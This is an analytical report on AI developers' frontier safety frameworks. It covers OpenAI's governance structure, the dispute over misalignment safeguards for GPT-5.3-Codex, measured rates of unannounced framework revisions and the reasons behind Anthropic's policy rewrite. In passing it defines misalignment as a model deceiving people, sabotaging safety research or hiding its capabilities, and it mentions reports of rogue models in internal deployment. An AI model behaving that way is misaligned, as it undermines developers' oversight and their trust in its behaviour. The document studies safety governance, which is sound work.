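Coggins and colleagues study one document in more depth, OpenAI's April 2025 framework. They use affordance theory, which began in psychology as the study of what actions an object makes possible for a given user. They ask whether the framework allows, encourages, requests, demands, discourages or refuses an action by people at OpenAI. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strongest terms because nobody can work around them.

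Coggins and colleagues first compared OpenAI's framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk. By their count, the framework requests evaluation of some risks in three categories, requests research in another three, and only allows evaluation in the other eighteen. OpenAI does test for some of those eighteen. The researchers note that it checked its o3 and o4-mini models for bias and false statements.

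Their analysis of who holds power is more informative. The framework defines "OpenAI Leadership" as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, can reject its recommendations, and "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". A model therefore does not need the group's approval, though a reader who saw only the group's long list of duties could easily assume that it did.

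Coggins and colleagues add that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board committee that oversees these decisions. They cite the 2024 announcement of the committee's creation, which can't show who was on it in 2025.

The paper's headline conclusion, that the framework does not guarantee any risk mitigation, is weaker than it sounds. The paper argues that the framework demands nothing partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". But that is true of every published policy, so by this argument no company could write a framework that demanded anything, however strict. The paper also applies the standard unevenly, since it concludes that the framework "refuses" to let the Safety Advisory Group block the leadership. "Refuse" is as strong as "demand", and the evidence for it is a sentence in the same PDF.

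They also find that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to release models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm. Their evidence is that OpenAI removed the labels "low" and "medium" because those labels had played no operational part in its work. "Allows" would fit that evidence better, because removing a label takes away a possible restriction without giving anyone a reason to release a model.

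Assessments of OpenAI's sentence about the board's power to reverse decisions depend heavily on the method used. The sentence's verb is on the third of Zhu's four rungs. Coggins and colleagues read the sentence as a "request" for intervention when necessary. Stelling and colleagues quote it to support a 90% score for board oversight, the joint highest of the twelve. These assessments are compatible, because few of these companies give their board the power to overrule management, and OpenAI doesn't promise that its board will use it.

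### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a disagreement about one clause became a public accusation that OpenAI had broken its own rules in its handling of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold, but the model had reached the pass mark on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI could not rule out that it met the threshold.

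*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the disputed clause in OpenAI's framework, which requires special safeguards against misalignment for models with High cybersecurity risk. Misalignment means behaviour that a model's developers did not intend, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what the model can do.

The Midas Project read OpenAI's requirement for safeguards as applying to any model with High cybersecurity capability. On that reading, OpenAI needed the safeguards before it deployed GPT-5.3-Codex, and it did not appear to have them. OpenAI replied that the requirement applies only when a model has High cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It believed the model lacked this ability and therefore did not need the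 safeguards.

Both sides accepted that OpenAI was the actor and that the model counted as High in cybersecurity. They disagreed about the trigger, specifically whether the rule had one condition or two.

OpenAI also told Nolan that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had tried to clarify the intended meaning in the system card. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

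These opinions are some evidence that the Midas Project's reading was the natural one. But they come from people who already knew what was at stake, and Gallagher was writing for the organisation that made the accusation. A fairer test of how the public understood the clause would be to show it to readers who had not heard of the dispute and measure how often they agreed, though this would not establish what OpenAI's drafters had meant.

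The framework's text could settle whether OpenAI had published autonomy as a condition. If the clause in force at release made High cybersecurity capability sufficient on its own, OpenAI's reading added a condition, and an explanation in a system card could not change the rule retroactively. If the clause supported both readings, its wording alone could not establish a violation. Either way, the card is good evidence of how OpenAI read its rule in February 2026, but weak evidence of what OpenAI meant when it published the framework ten months earlier.

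The text could not settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this ability, and it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because the substitute tests had not shown any. If it had applied the "cannot rule out" standard to both, it might have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

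A violation could have led to a fine under California's law. The state attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The system card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a later model that OpenAI also treated as High in cybersecurity, has a section headed "Misalignment risks and internal deployment". The heading shows that OpenAI addressed the subject, but not that it accepted the Midas Project's reading.

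The safeguard was in dispute again in July 2026. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), some experts were questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. Reading the clause cannot answer that question, because it is about what OpenAI did.

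## Comparing versions: which changes the company announced

When a company revises its framework, it usually publishes some explanation of the changes. To check whether the explanation is complete, a researcher has to compare the old and new texts commitment by commitment, then look for each difference in the company's account. Zhu did this for twelve version pairs (two consecutive versions of one framework) and calculated the silent revision rate, which is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. Zhu later re-examined many of the codes and published revised figures, which differ from the originals in important ways.

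### Tracing commitments from one version to the next

Software can mark every difference between two files in seconds, but it treats a corrected comma and a deleted promise alike. It also loses track of a commitment that the company has moved and reworded. So a coder takes each commitment in the earlier version and looks for its counterpart, the passage in the later version that covers the same matter. The coder then goes through the later version for commitments that have no predecessor. There are six possible outcomes:

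| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retained | No material change | A capability level gets a new number but keeps its wording |
| Strengthened | The company binds itself more tightly | Hypothetical: testing every six months becomes testing every three |
| Weakened | The company binds itself less tightly | xAI "would take steps" against an imminent threat, and later "may take steps" |
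| Removed | The later version has no counterpart | Meta stops stating that it intends to keep releasing models openly |
| Relocated | The commitment survives only in a companion document or a list of recommendations | Anthropic moves a promise about how staff can raise concerns into its noncompliance policy |
| Added | The earlier version has no predecessor | Hypothetical: a company promises outside audits for the first time |

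Some changes make a commitment stricter in one respect and weaker in another. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind promised that a corporate governance body would review the safety case before a model's "general availability deployment". Version 3.0 extended the review to every external deployment, which is stricter, but assigned it to an unspecified "governance function", which is vaguer. Zhu codes such changes as weakened and flags them as mixed. This rule noticeably increases the number of weakenings, since 54 of the 480 material changes in the revised coding are mixed.

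### What companies publish about their revisions

The corpus contains 19 pairs of consecutive labelled versions. Companies accounted for the revisions in four ways:

| Kind of account | What the reader gets | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Redline | A marked-up copy showing every textual difference | 5, all Anthropic |
| Itemised changelog | A list of individual changes | 6: two from Anthropic, one each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft |
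| Narrative | Prose about the revision, usually an announcement post | 4: two from Google DeepMind, one each from Anthropic and Naver |
| None | Nothing | 4, all xAI |

Anthropic is the only company that publishes redlines. It has published them for five of its eight revisions, but not for the largest, the rewrite that became version 3.0 in February 2026. Readers of xAI's documents have to compare the versions themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that without a changelog, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has adapted a commitment or weakened it.

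A change counts as announced only if the company pointed it out in its own publications. Readers of *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a guide to the 2026 rewrite by the research organisation GovAI, might learn of changes that Anthropic had not pointed out, but those changes would still count as silent.

The twelve pairs that Zhu traced consist of eight with a changelog or narrative and xAI's four. For each material change in the eight, the coder asks what a person would learn from reading the company's account and nothing else:

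- The change is *announced* if the reader would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.
- It is *partially announced* if the reader would learn that the company had changed something about this commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not how.
- It is *silent* if the reader would learn neither.

Meta announced one of the clearest weakenings in the corpus. Its 2025 framework ruled out releasing any model externally if it reached the "high" risk threshold. Its 2026 framework allows release if Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards are sufficient, and Meta wrote in the changelog that it had changed the measure from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." OpenAI also announced that it was dropping persuasion from the risks it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability, and OpenAI wrote in the changelog that it would address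 persuasion through other policies.

### The two rates, worked through for Microsoft

Partial announcements could count for or against the company, so there are two versions of the rate:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The strict rate measures how often a reader would fail to learn what happened to a commitment. The lenient rate measures how often the account would not even point the reader to the right subject. The strict rate minus the lenient rate is the share of partial announcements.

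Microsoft published its framework in February 2025 and a revised version a year later, with a changelog of six items and 291 words. One item was "Adjusting the cadence by which we repeat deeper capability assessment", to match emerging industry standards. Microsoft had originally promised a deeper assessment at least every six months, but in the revised version it promised to repeat one only if the deployed model's risk profile changes materially, for instance because users can now fine-tune it. Someone who read only the changelog would know that the timing had changed, but could easily assume that Microsoft would test more often. Zhu coded the change as partially announced.

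Microsoft also deleted its definition of "frontier capabilities", the term that determines which models get the deeper assessment. It did not list this change among the six items.

In the revised coding, Microsoft made 21 material changes, of which it announced 3, partially announced 5 and left 13 silent:

strict rate = (13 + 5) ÷ 21 = 18 ÷ 21 = 0.86

lenient rate = 13 ÷ 21 = 0.62

With only 21 changes, recoding a single one can move either rate by almost five percentage points. In the original coding, 4 changes were announced, 3 were partially announced and 14 were silent, which gave a strict rate of 0.81 and a lenient rate of 0.67. Compared with those rates, the re-examination made Microsoft look worse on one measure and better on the other.

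Zhu uses "silent" only to describe what a reader can observe, and makes no claim about motive. A company may leave a change unannounced without meaning to conceal it. For example, whoever wrote Microsoft's changelog may have seen deleting the definition as tidying up.

### Three changes, before and after

In its first framework, from September 2023, Anthropic made a general promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build larger models outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Zhu traces this promise to a passage in version 2.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in October 2024. The passage covers a model that needs the stricter protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) before Anthropic can put them in place. Until it can, Anthropic promises to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The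 change is a silent weakening in the original coding because Zhu found nothing about it in Anthropic's changelog.

The new passage is weaker than the old one, but Anthropic did not drop pausing from its policy in 2024. Any interim measures had to provide the same level of assurance as the ASL-3 protections they stood in for. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic also promised to pause training if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place. A coder who compared the old passage with this one would still have recorded a weakening, because it covers fewer situations, but a much smaller one. Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitments in version 3.0 and said so publicly. The main text of the first version of Zhu's paper wrongly attributes the "act promptly" wording to version 3.0, although the appendix attributes it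 to the correct version.

In the second example, OpenAI promised in the 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases" so that outsiders could test its models in more depth. Zhu found no counterpart in the 2025 version and no mention of the removal among the changelog's twelve items. This shows that OpenAI withdrew a public promise without pointing out the change. OpenAI may have continued to give outsiders access anyway, and the removal of the promise does not mean that the new version gives them no role.

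OpenAI's changelog also left out a change to which models the company would assess. In the beta, OpenAI had promised to run evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. Under a footnote in the 2025 version, models derived from one already judged to be below the High threshold will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures". This covers models that OpenAI has fine-tuned, compressed or distilled (trained to imitate the original). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, also concluded from his own reading that the changelog was incomplete, and he told readers not to rely on it.

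Google DeepMind replaced its "2x" threshold for automated AI research with one based on "historical rates", but only partly announced the change. Its announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened", so a reader would know that the definitions had changed but would expect them to be more precise. The definition for automated AI research had instead lost its example and its baseline.

Zhu's note on this change concerns the missing numbers, but another edit may matter more. The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, so a model could cross it before anyone had used it that way. The new threshold covers only a model that "has been used" for this, so on a literal reading it no longer gives advance warning.

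### How much goes unannounced

Zhu coded 710 commitments across the twelve pairs. In the revised results, the strict rate for the eight pairs with an account is 64% and the lenient rate is 30%. Based on the category figures, the companies made 392 material changes in those pairs. They announced about 140, partially announced about 134 and did not announce about 118. The companies therefore at least partially announced most changes, but a reader who relied on their accounts would have learned the direction of only about a third.

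The rates vary with what the commitment is about:

| Subject of the commitment | Changes | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 67 | 78% | 36% |
| Testing methods | 58 | 72% | 41% |
| Safeguards | 34 | 71% | 29% |
| Disclosure | 42 | 69% | 29% |
| Triggers and thresholds | 60 | 60% | 18% |
| Outside involvement | 17 | 59% | 41% |
| Security | 29 | 55% | 24% |
| Consequences of a test result | 57 | 53% | 28% |
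| Scope of testing | 28 | 46% | 25% |

Companies gave some indication of about four in five threshold changes, a higher share than for any other category. This is not surprising, since thresholds are the best-known part of a framework. But companies made the direction of the change clear for only two in five threshold changes, and for about one in five governance changes, such as changes to who approves a release. Several of these categories are small, so their exact order means little.

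A longer account does not seem to help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had 14,274 words, and its strict rate was 73% in the original coding. Google DeepMind's changelog for version 3.1 had 358 words and a rate of 56%. Across the eight pairs, the strict rate was almost unrelated to word count (rank correlation −0.17), but it tended to be lower when the company listed more separate items (−0.58). With only eight pairs, a correlation of that size could arise by chance.

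The comparison between lists and prose is also suggestive. In the original coding, the strict rate was 74% for narrative accounts and 63% for itemised ones. Zhu checked all 56 ways to pick three pairs out of eight and found that four of them (7%) produced a gap at least as large. On the lenient measure, the rates were nearly the same (54% against 52%).

Zhu still recommends that laws already requiring companies to justify a revision also require them to list each material change and its direction. The statistics only weakly support this recommendation. The Microsoft and Google DeepMind examples support it better, because in both cases one more clause would have told readers what they needed to know.

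### Did the frameworks get weaker?

In the revised results, 75% of the traced changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Zhu reports this as a count of commitments, so it does not measure how much less safe the companies became.

The percentage covers only changes to old commitments, so it leaves out additions, which can make up most of a revision. In the original coding, Meta's 2026 framework weakened or removed 11 commitments, strengthened 12 and added 57. Across all twelve pairs in the same coding, there were 229 weakenings, 70 strengthenings and 174 additions, so weakenings made up 77% of the traced changes but only 48% of all material changes. Not every addition is an improvement, because under the codebook even a new sentence about what a company "may" do counts as an addition.

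Removing a commitment can also be neutral or even good for safety. Meta dropped a statement about releasing models openly, and OpenAI dropped a promise of outside access. Both count as removals, but many people worried about severe risks would welcome Meta's, because a company cannot recall a model after releasing it for anyone to download.

Commitments also differ in importance, but the count gives each the same weight. For OpenAI's 2025 revision, the original coding has 29 weakenings or removals and only 2 strengthenings. By contrast, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. An independent review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is mixed. It praises the new version's more sensible structure and much better treatment of misalignment during internal deployment, where the beta had one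 sentence on alignment, but objects that OpenAI mostly does not specify how much assurance its safeguards must provide, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". All three descriptions could be accurate, because OpenAI may have improved its thinking about some of the largest risks while loosening many smaller promises.

Companies were also less forthcoming about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, there was no clear difference. The two measures differ only in how they treat partial announcements, so companies seem to have mentioned weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but to have been vaguer about which way the commitment had moved. The phrases "adjusting the cadence" and "sharpened" fit this pattern well.

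In the first version of the paper, Zhu used this asymmetry to choose between two explanations. One was structural secrecy, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in her study of the *Challenger* launch decision. Specialists in a large organisation each see only their own part of it, so the people who write a changelog would miss some changes, good and bad alike. The other was decoupling, which would lead a company to publicise what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu argued that the results fitted decoupling better.

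The revised figures weaken this argument, because the asymmetry appears on only one of the two measures. In the original coding, weakenings went unannounced more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs, but there were few strengthenings to compare. OpenAI's pair had two, and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and Naver's pair had three each. Two pairs had as many as twelve, and their results pointed in opposite directions. A simpler explanation, which involves neither theory, is that writers of announcements like to sound positive, and "we strengthened our testing" sounds positive while also stating the direction of the change.

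### How far to trust the numbers

One concern is that Zhu both held the hypothesis and settled the disputed codes. In the first version, Zhu replied that the first round of review had moved codes against the strict finding, but the published counts don't support that. The review changed 46 codes from silent to partially announced, which lowers the lenient rate and leaves the strict rate unchanged. It also changed eight from announced to partially announced, which raises the strict rate. A better reply is that sceptics can contest each released code.

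Anthropic's Claude models also did the first round of coding, and Anthropic has the most versions in the corpus. There is no obvious sign that the models favoured Anthropic. In the original coding, its strict rate was 65%, close to the overall 67%, and 87% of its traced changes were weakenings, compared with 70% for the other companies. But this is weak evidence, because an impartial coder might have given Anthropic even higher figures. A proper test would be to have people or another developer's model code the same pairs.

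Agreement was also weakest for announcement status. Where the coder has to choose between announced, partially announced and silent, alpha is between 0.60 and 0.71, around Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. Alpha is higher over all 710 rows, at about 0.85, because many of those rows involve no choice: the commitment did not change materially or the company published no account.

One passage in Anthropic's account of version 3.0 shows why choosing a code is hard. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring its policy to adopt "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu cites this passage for two changes, coding the end of the unilateral pause as announced and the removal of a promise to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as partially announced. The removal is only partially announced because Anthropic had described the group of commitments but not this one.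 But under the codebook, a change can count as announced if the company names the group and gives the direction, and "more realistic" arguably gives the direction. The main text of Zhu's first version listed the same removal among the changes that Anthropic did not identify, so there is a case for giving it any of the three codes.

Disagreements like this one have a large effect on the results. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the original coding, because many changes moved from silent to partially announced. The strict rate only fell from 67% to 64%. The revised lenient rate is far outside the original 95% confidence interval of 48% to 58%, which did not allow for the main source of uncertainty, coders changing their minds about what counts as a mention. The strict rate is therefore the better one to cite. It means that in about two-thirds of cases, the company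 did not tell readers in its account that this commitment had changed in this direction. The study does not support the claim that companies hid two-thirds of their changes.

The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. If a company rewrites a paragraph without mentioning it, a coder who finds three commitments there will record three silent changes, while a coder who finds one will record one. Zhu tested this by grouping the original codes by section of the framework, which left 99 units. If a section counts as announced when at least one of its changes was announced, the strict rate falls to 49%. If a section counts as silent when more than half of its changes were silent, the rate is 66%. Zhu considers both levels useful, because someone who cares about a single promise is in a different position from someone reading the whole document.

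The 64% also excludes pairs with a redline and xAI's pairs, which have no account of the changes to check. Redlined pairs would automatically score zero because a redline shows every change, and Zhu concedes that this is partly circular. A reader of a redline still has to work out which marked passages matter and in which direction they move. Companies also choose when to publish one, and Anthropic chose not to for its largest revision, so a good record on redlined revisions may partly reflect how small they were. Excluding xAI leaves the least informative company out of the rate. Treating its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

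It is hard to say whether any of these figures is high, because nobody seems to have calculated a silent revision rate for banks' risk policies, aviation safety rules or the terms of online services. Zhu acknowledges that the study has no such comparison. The 64% rate may be unusually bad, or it may be normal when an organisation summarises a long document in a short list.

No one appears to have published an independent replication yet. Microsoft's two versions would be a practical place to start, since the earlier one has 40 commitments to trace and the changelog takes about a minute to read.

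## Why a text changed: reading revisions in context

Comparing two versions of a framework shows what the company changed but not why. The company usually gives a reason, and its critics usually suspect a different one. Evidence helps decide between them only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. A company's statement that it has learned from experience is weak evidence, because a company that had learned nothing might well say the same.

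### Six explanations

A company may have changed a rule because it learned that the old one worked badly. Good evidence of this would be a specific problem recorded before the revision, followed by a change that addresses that problem and little else. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic lengthened the period after which it would fully reassess a model, from three months of accumulated improvements to six. Its changelog explained that the shorter schedule had led teams to test frequently rather than develop more thorough tests and better methods. Test records from before the change could confirm this, but only Anthropic has them.

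If competition led a company to revise its rules, we would expect it to loosen the ones that slow it down or reduce its sales and leave the others alone. The company may also mention rivals in the new text, as OpenAI did in its 2025 clause about lowering safeguards in response to a competitor. But that clause is little evidence of OpenAI's reasons for the rest of the revision.

The strongest evidence that political pressure changed a text is an official's request for the particular change that the company then made. Comparing companies also helps, since pressure from Washington should affect American developers most. Zhu found that Naver, a South Korean company, weakened or removed 11 commitments in its revision and strengthened 4. The count is rough because Naver's earlier text is only a summary. Still, companies evidently loosen frameworks for reasons other than American politics.

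Legal drafting leaves more traces in the text. Lawyers may borrow a statute's definitions and deadlines, move material into a separate compliance document, or replace "will" with "may" although the procedure stays the same. If a law were driving companies to soften their promises, weakenings should become more common around the date it took effect. We can check this roughly for California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, using Zhu's figures. Weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in revisions completed before that date and 72% in later ones. These figures give no sign that the law had an effect, but there are too few revisions to rule one out, and companies may have prepared early.

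A company may also revise a document because its intended readers have changed. A framework that began as instructions for staff may become a document for regulators and customers, with the detailed procedures moved to an internal manual. The manual would show whether the company kept those procedures, but outsiders rarely see such manuals.

Finally, a developer may revise the text to match a change it has already made in practice. To show this, a researcher needs evidence that the new practice came before the revision, such as a system card, an incident report or testimony from staff. A new sentence in the framework cannot show whether staff had already started or stopped doing what it describes.

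### Why timing is weak evidence

Something is nearly always happening to a large AI company, so the events that journalists often use to explain a revision may have fallen in the same week by chance. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, most recently version 3.4 in July 2026. If the company has a major political, legal or commercial story in one week out of three, about three of the nine versions would appear during such a week by chance.

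Dates are more useful for ruling out an explanation than for confirming one. OpenAI's second framework came out in April 2025, shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The bad publicity did not start the revision, because OpenAI (2025) had already said in February that it was working on one, with changes to its risk thresholds and safeguards, and planned to publish it that year. The publicity could still have affected the final wording or the release date. The shorter reviews could also have begun before February, so the dates don't rule out that OpenAI rewrote its rules to fit them.

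### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 is the most disputed revision of any framework so far. These are the main changes, based on the policy itself and on the comparison by GovAI:

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | No training or deployment until they keep risk acceptable | Delay promised only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
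| Protecting models from theft by states | A requirement for future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, with a written safety argument due at the first | One threshold, at AI that could compress two years of progress into one |
| Plans for better safeguards | Required levels of protection, the higher ones largely undefined | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |
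| Public reporting | Overviews of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models |

Anthropic's old promise was more conditional than many people remember. In version 2.2, Anthropic called its policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but a footnote allowed the company to lower its protections if a competitor was about to cross one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. As GovAI describes the revision, Anthropic used to start from strict protections that it might relax if others lagged, and now it starts from looser ones that it will tighten if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

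Under its new terms, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor at that level can make a strong safety case and Anthropic cannot yet match them. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either scenario applies.

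#### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: test results were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and the higher requirements would be very hard for a single company to meet.

Ambiguous test results explain why Anthropic wanted different thresholds better than they explain why it dropped the promise to stop. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic seems to have learned from this that the rule was badly designed. Still, a company that can't tell whether it has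 crossed a line could keep the rule and assume that it has, which is what Anthropic says it had been doing.

The evidence for the third reason is incomplete. To show how hard the higher requirements were, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which calls its top security level, SL5, "currently not possible". But the standard that Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations is roughly SL4, one level lower, and the quotation does not show that SL4 was impossible. Anthropic had left its most demanding safety levels largely undefined, so they might eventually have required SL5.

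In the policy itself, Anthropic explains the change mainly by citing competition. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, made the same case to TIME. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, by Duffy and Eadicicco, quotes him as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested something similar, that no single company could slow down without regulation.

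Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It was removing a rule because it expected that a pause would put it behind, though no pause had yet done so.

Competition could still have mattered, either because Anthropic worried that less careful companies would take the lead or because it worried about its revenue. Either motive would lead it to drop a unilateral pause. The promise to delay when it is clearly ahead fits the first motive slightly better, because a company interested only in revenue would have little reason to hold back a product that nobody else could sell. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead, so the promise may constrain it very little.

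News reports are a poor substitute for the company's own words here. Duffy and Eadicicco write that Anthropic said the old policy's shortcomings could hinder its ability to compete in a growing market, which would be an admission of a commercial motive. Anthropic's post doesn't say this, and where it mentions "competitiveness", it is describing the government's priorities. They also write that Anthropic suggested its hope of encouraging similar policies elsewhere had not worked out, although Anthropic lists this among the successes. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* attributes to Anthropic a rule that it would not stop developing a dangerous model once a competitor had released a comparable one. The policy has no such rule, though it is a fair inference from the scenarios in which Anthropic does promise a delay.

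#### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy on Tuesday 24 February. The same day, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive until the end of the week to relax the company's restrictions on military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. News outlets soon linked the two events, in headlines such as Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, and Futurism argued that the timing "can't be overlooked". Some coverage was unclear even about the order of events. Duffy and Eadicicco dated the ultimatum to Tuesday in one paragraph and to the day before the policy change in another.

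Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that the revision was unrelated to the negotiations, according to Gizmodo. An updated version of the CNN report, carried by the local broadcaster KRDO, quotes an unnamed source who called the change "separate and unrelated". These denials are weak evidence, because Anthropic would have had reason to deny a link whether or not there was one.

The subject of the dispute is much better evidence. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), Anthropic was refusing to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's safety framework covers catastrophic risks, and a separate usage policy covers other concerns. Ending the pause promise gave the Pentagon neither of the uses it wanted. It didn't end the dispute either. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety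 Newsletter #69* later remarked that no other AI company had faced sanctions equivalent to Anthropic's.

The drafting history also suggests that the Pentagon's ultimatum did not cause the rewrite. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he had been pushing for it since February 2025, before Anthropic signed the Pentagon contract that summer. The ultimatum came on the day the policy was published, too late to explain a 19-page document released with a roadmap and a first Risk Report.

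The record counts against the claim that Anthropic gave up its pause promise in response to Hegseth's demand, but it doesn't rule out other political influences. Axios reported on 15 February that the negotiations had already gone on for months, so the dispute could have affected when Anthropic published the change or how it presented it. Anthropic itself names the political climate as a reason.

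#### Critics and defenders

The Center for AI Safety sees version 3.0 as part of a trend in which AI companies weaken their commitments "as profit incentives grow". The trend is real, but it could have several other causes, including that the companies all found their early frameworks were badly designed. To show that profit was the cause, the Center would need more direct evidence about the decision, such as an internal estimate of what a pause would cost. It also describes the old promise as one "to never release catastrophically harmful AI", which leaves out the escape clause and the condition about safeguards.

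Futurism calls the argument from competition "spurious" because Anthropic could have continued to lead by example until the political climate changed. GovAI's researchers disliked the revision at first but became more positive. They argue that Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had kept and honoured the promise. If it had kept the promise and later used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The researchers prefer a company that admits what it will not do, though they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

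Much of this disagreement is about whether the revision was a good idea, which is a separate question from why Anthropic made it. GovAI could be right about the merits even if Anthropic's main motive was revenue.

GovAI also passes on a reason for the change that combines learning with self-interest. Under the old rules, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. If staff felt that pressure, the company had learned something important about its policy and also stood to gain from changing it.

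Competition is the best-supported explanation for the end of the unilateral pause, because Anthropic gives it in the policy, Kaplan gave it in an interview, and both promises of delay depend on what competitors do. Learning from experience accounts well for the new reports. Anthropic says it found a similar report from May 2025 useful, and it has now made such reports regular. Law explains some smaller changes. In a footnote, Anthropic separates its own use of "catastrophic risk" from the definition in California's statute, and it covers legal requirements that go beyond the policy in other documents. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its promises about security audits to one of these documents and had not mentioned the move in its account of the revision.

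Some changes remain unexplained. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without giving a reason in the document. GovAI guesses that the company no longer considers them likely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy covers. The arguments about competition or regulation would not account for this removal, which is a good reason to explain each change in a revision separately.

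### Microsoft and the twelve-month interval

Review intervals are a good place to look for the influence of law, because laws and codes often specify a number. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Zhu describes it, requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. If a developer changed its framework review from every six months to every twelve and cited its regulatory obligations, the new interval would match the code's.

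Even then, the law would be only part of the explanation. The code allows at most twelve months between reviews, so a company that reviewed its framework every six months would also comply. The code would explain why the company chose twelve months rather than fifteen, but not why it wanted fewer reviews. Possible reasons include saving staff time or finding that little changed in six months.

Legal requirements plausibly influenced Microsoft's February 2026 revision, which came out a month after California's law took effect. But the changelog also records that Microsoft replaced six-monthly model assessments with a testing schedule that has no fixed interval, which a yearly review of the framework doesn't explain. Microsoft attributed the change to emerging industry standards, which could include regulators' codes but could equally mean competitors' practices. Microsoft's drafting notes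 could show which standard it had in mind, and a similar change at other companies covered by the same rules would make the legal explanation more likely.

### When text and practice change separately

A company can change its text, its practice, both or neither:

| | Practice stays the same | Practice changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Text stays the same** | Staff carry on as before | OpenAI makes new monitoring mandatory in August 2026 under its 2025 framework |
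| **Text changes** | Anthropic drops the pause promise but keeps its existing protections | Anthropic adds Risk Reports to its policy and publishes the first one |

Anthropic's version 3.0 shows that a company can weaken its policy text without changing its practice. GovAI found that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard, and Anthropic promised to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it activated in May 2025. The pause rule had never forced Anthropic to stop, so removing it required no immediate change. Any effect will come when Anthropic has a model it cannot make safe enough, because the old rule would have required it to stop or publicly invoke an exception.

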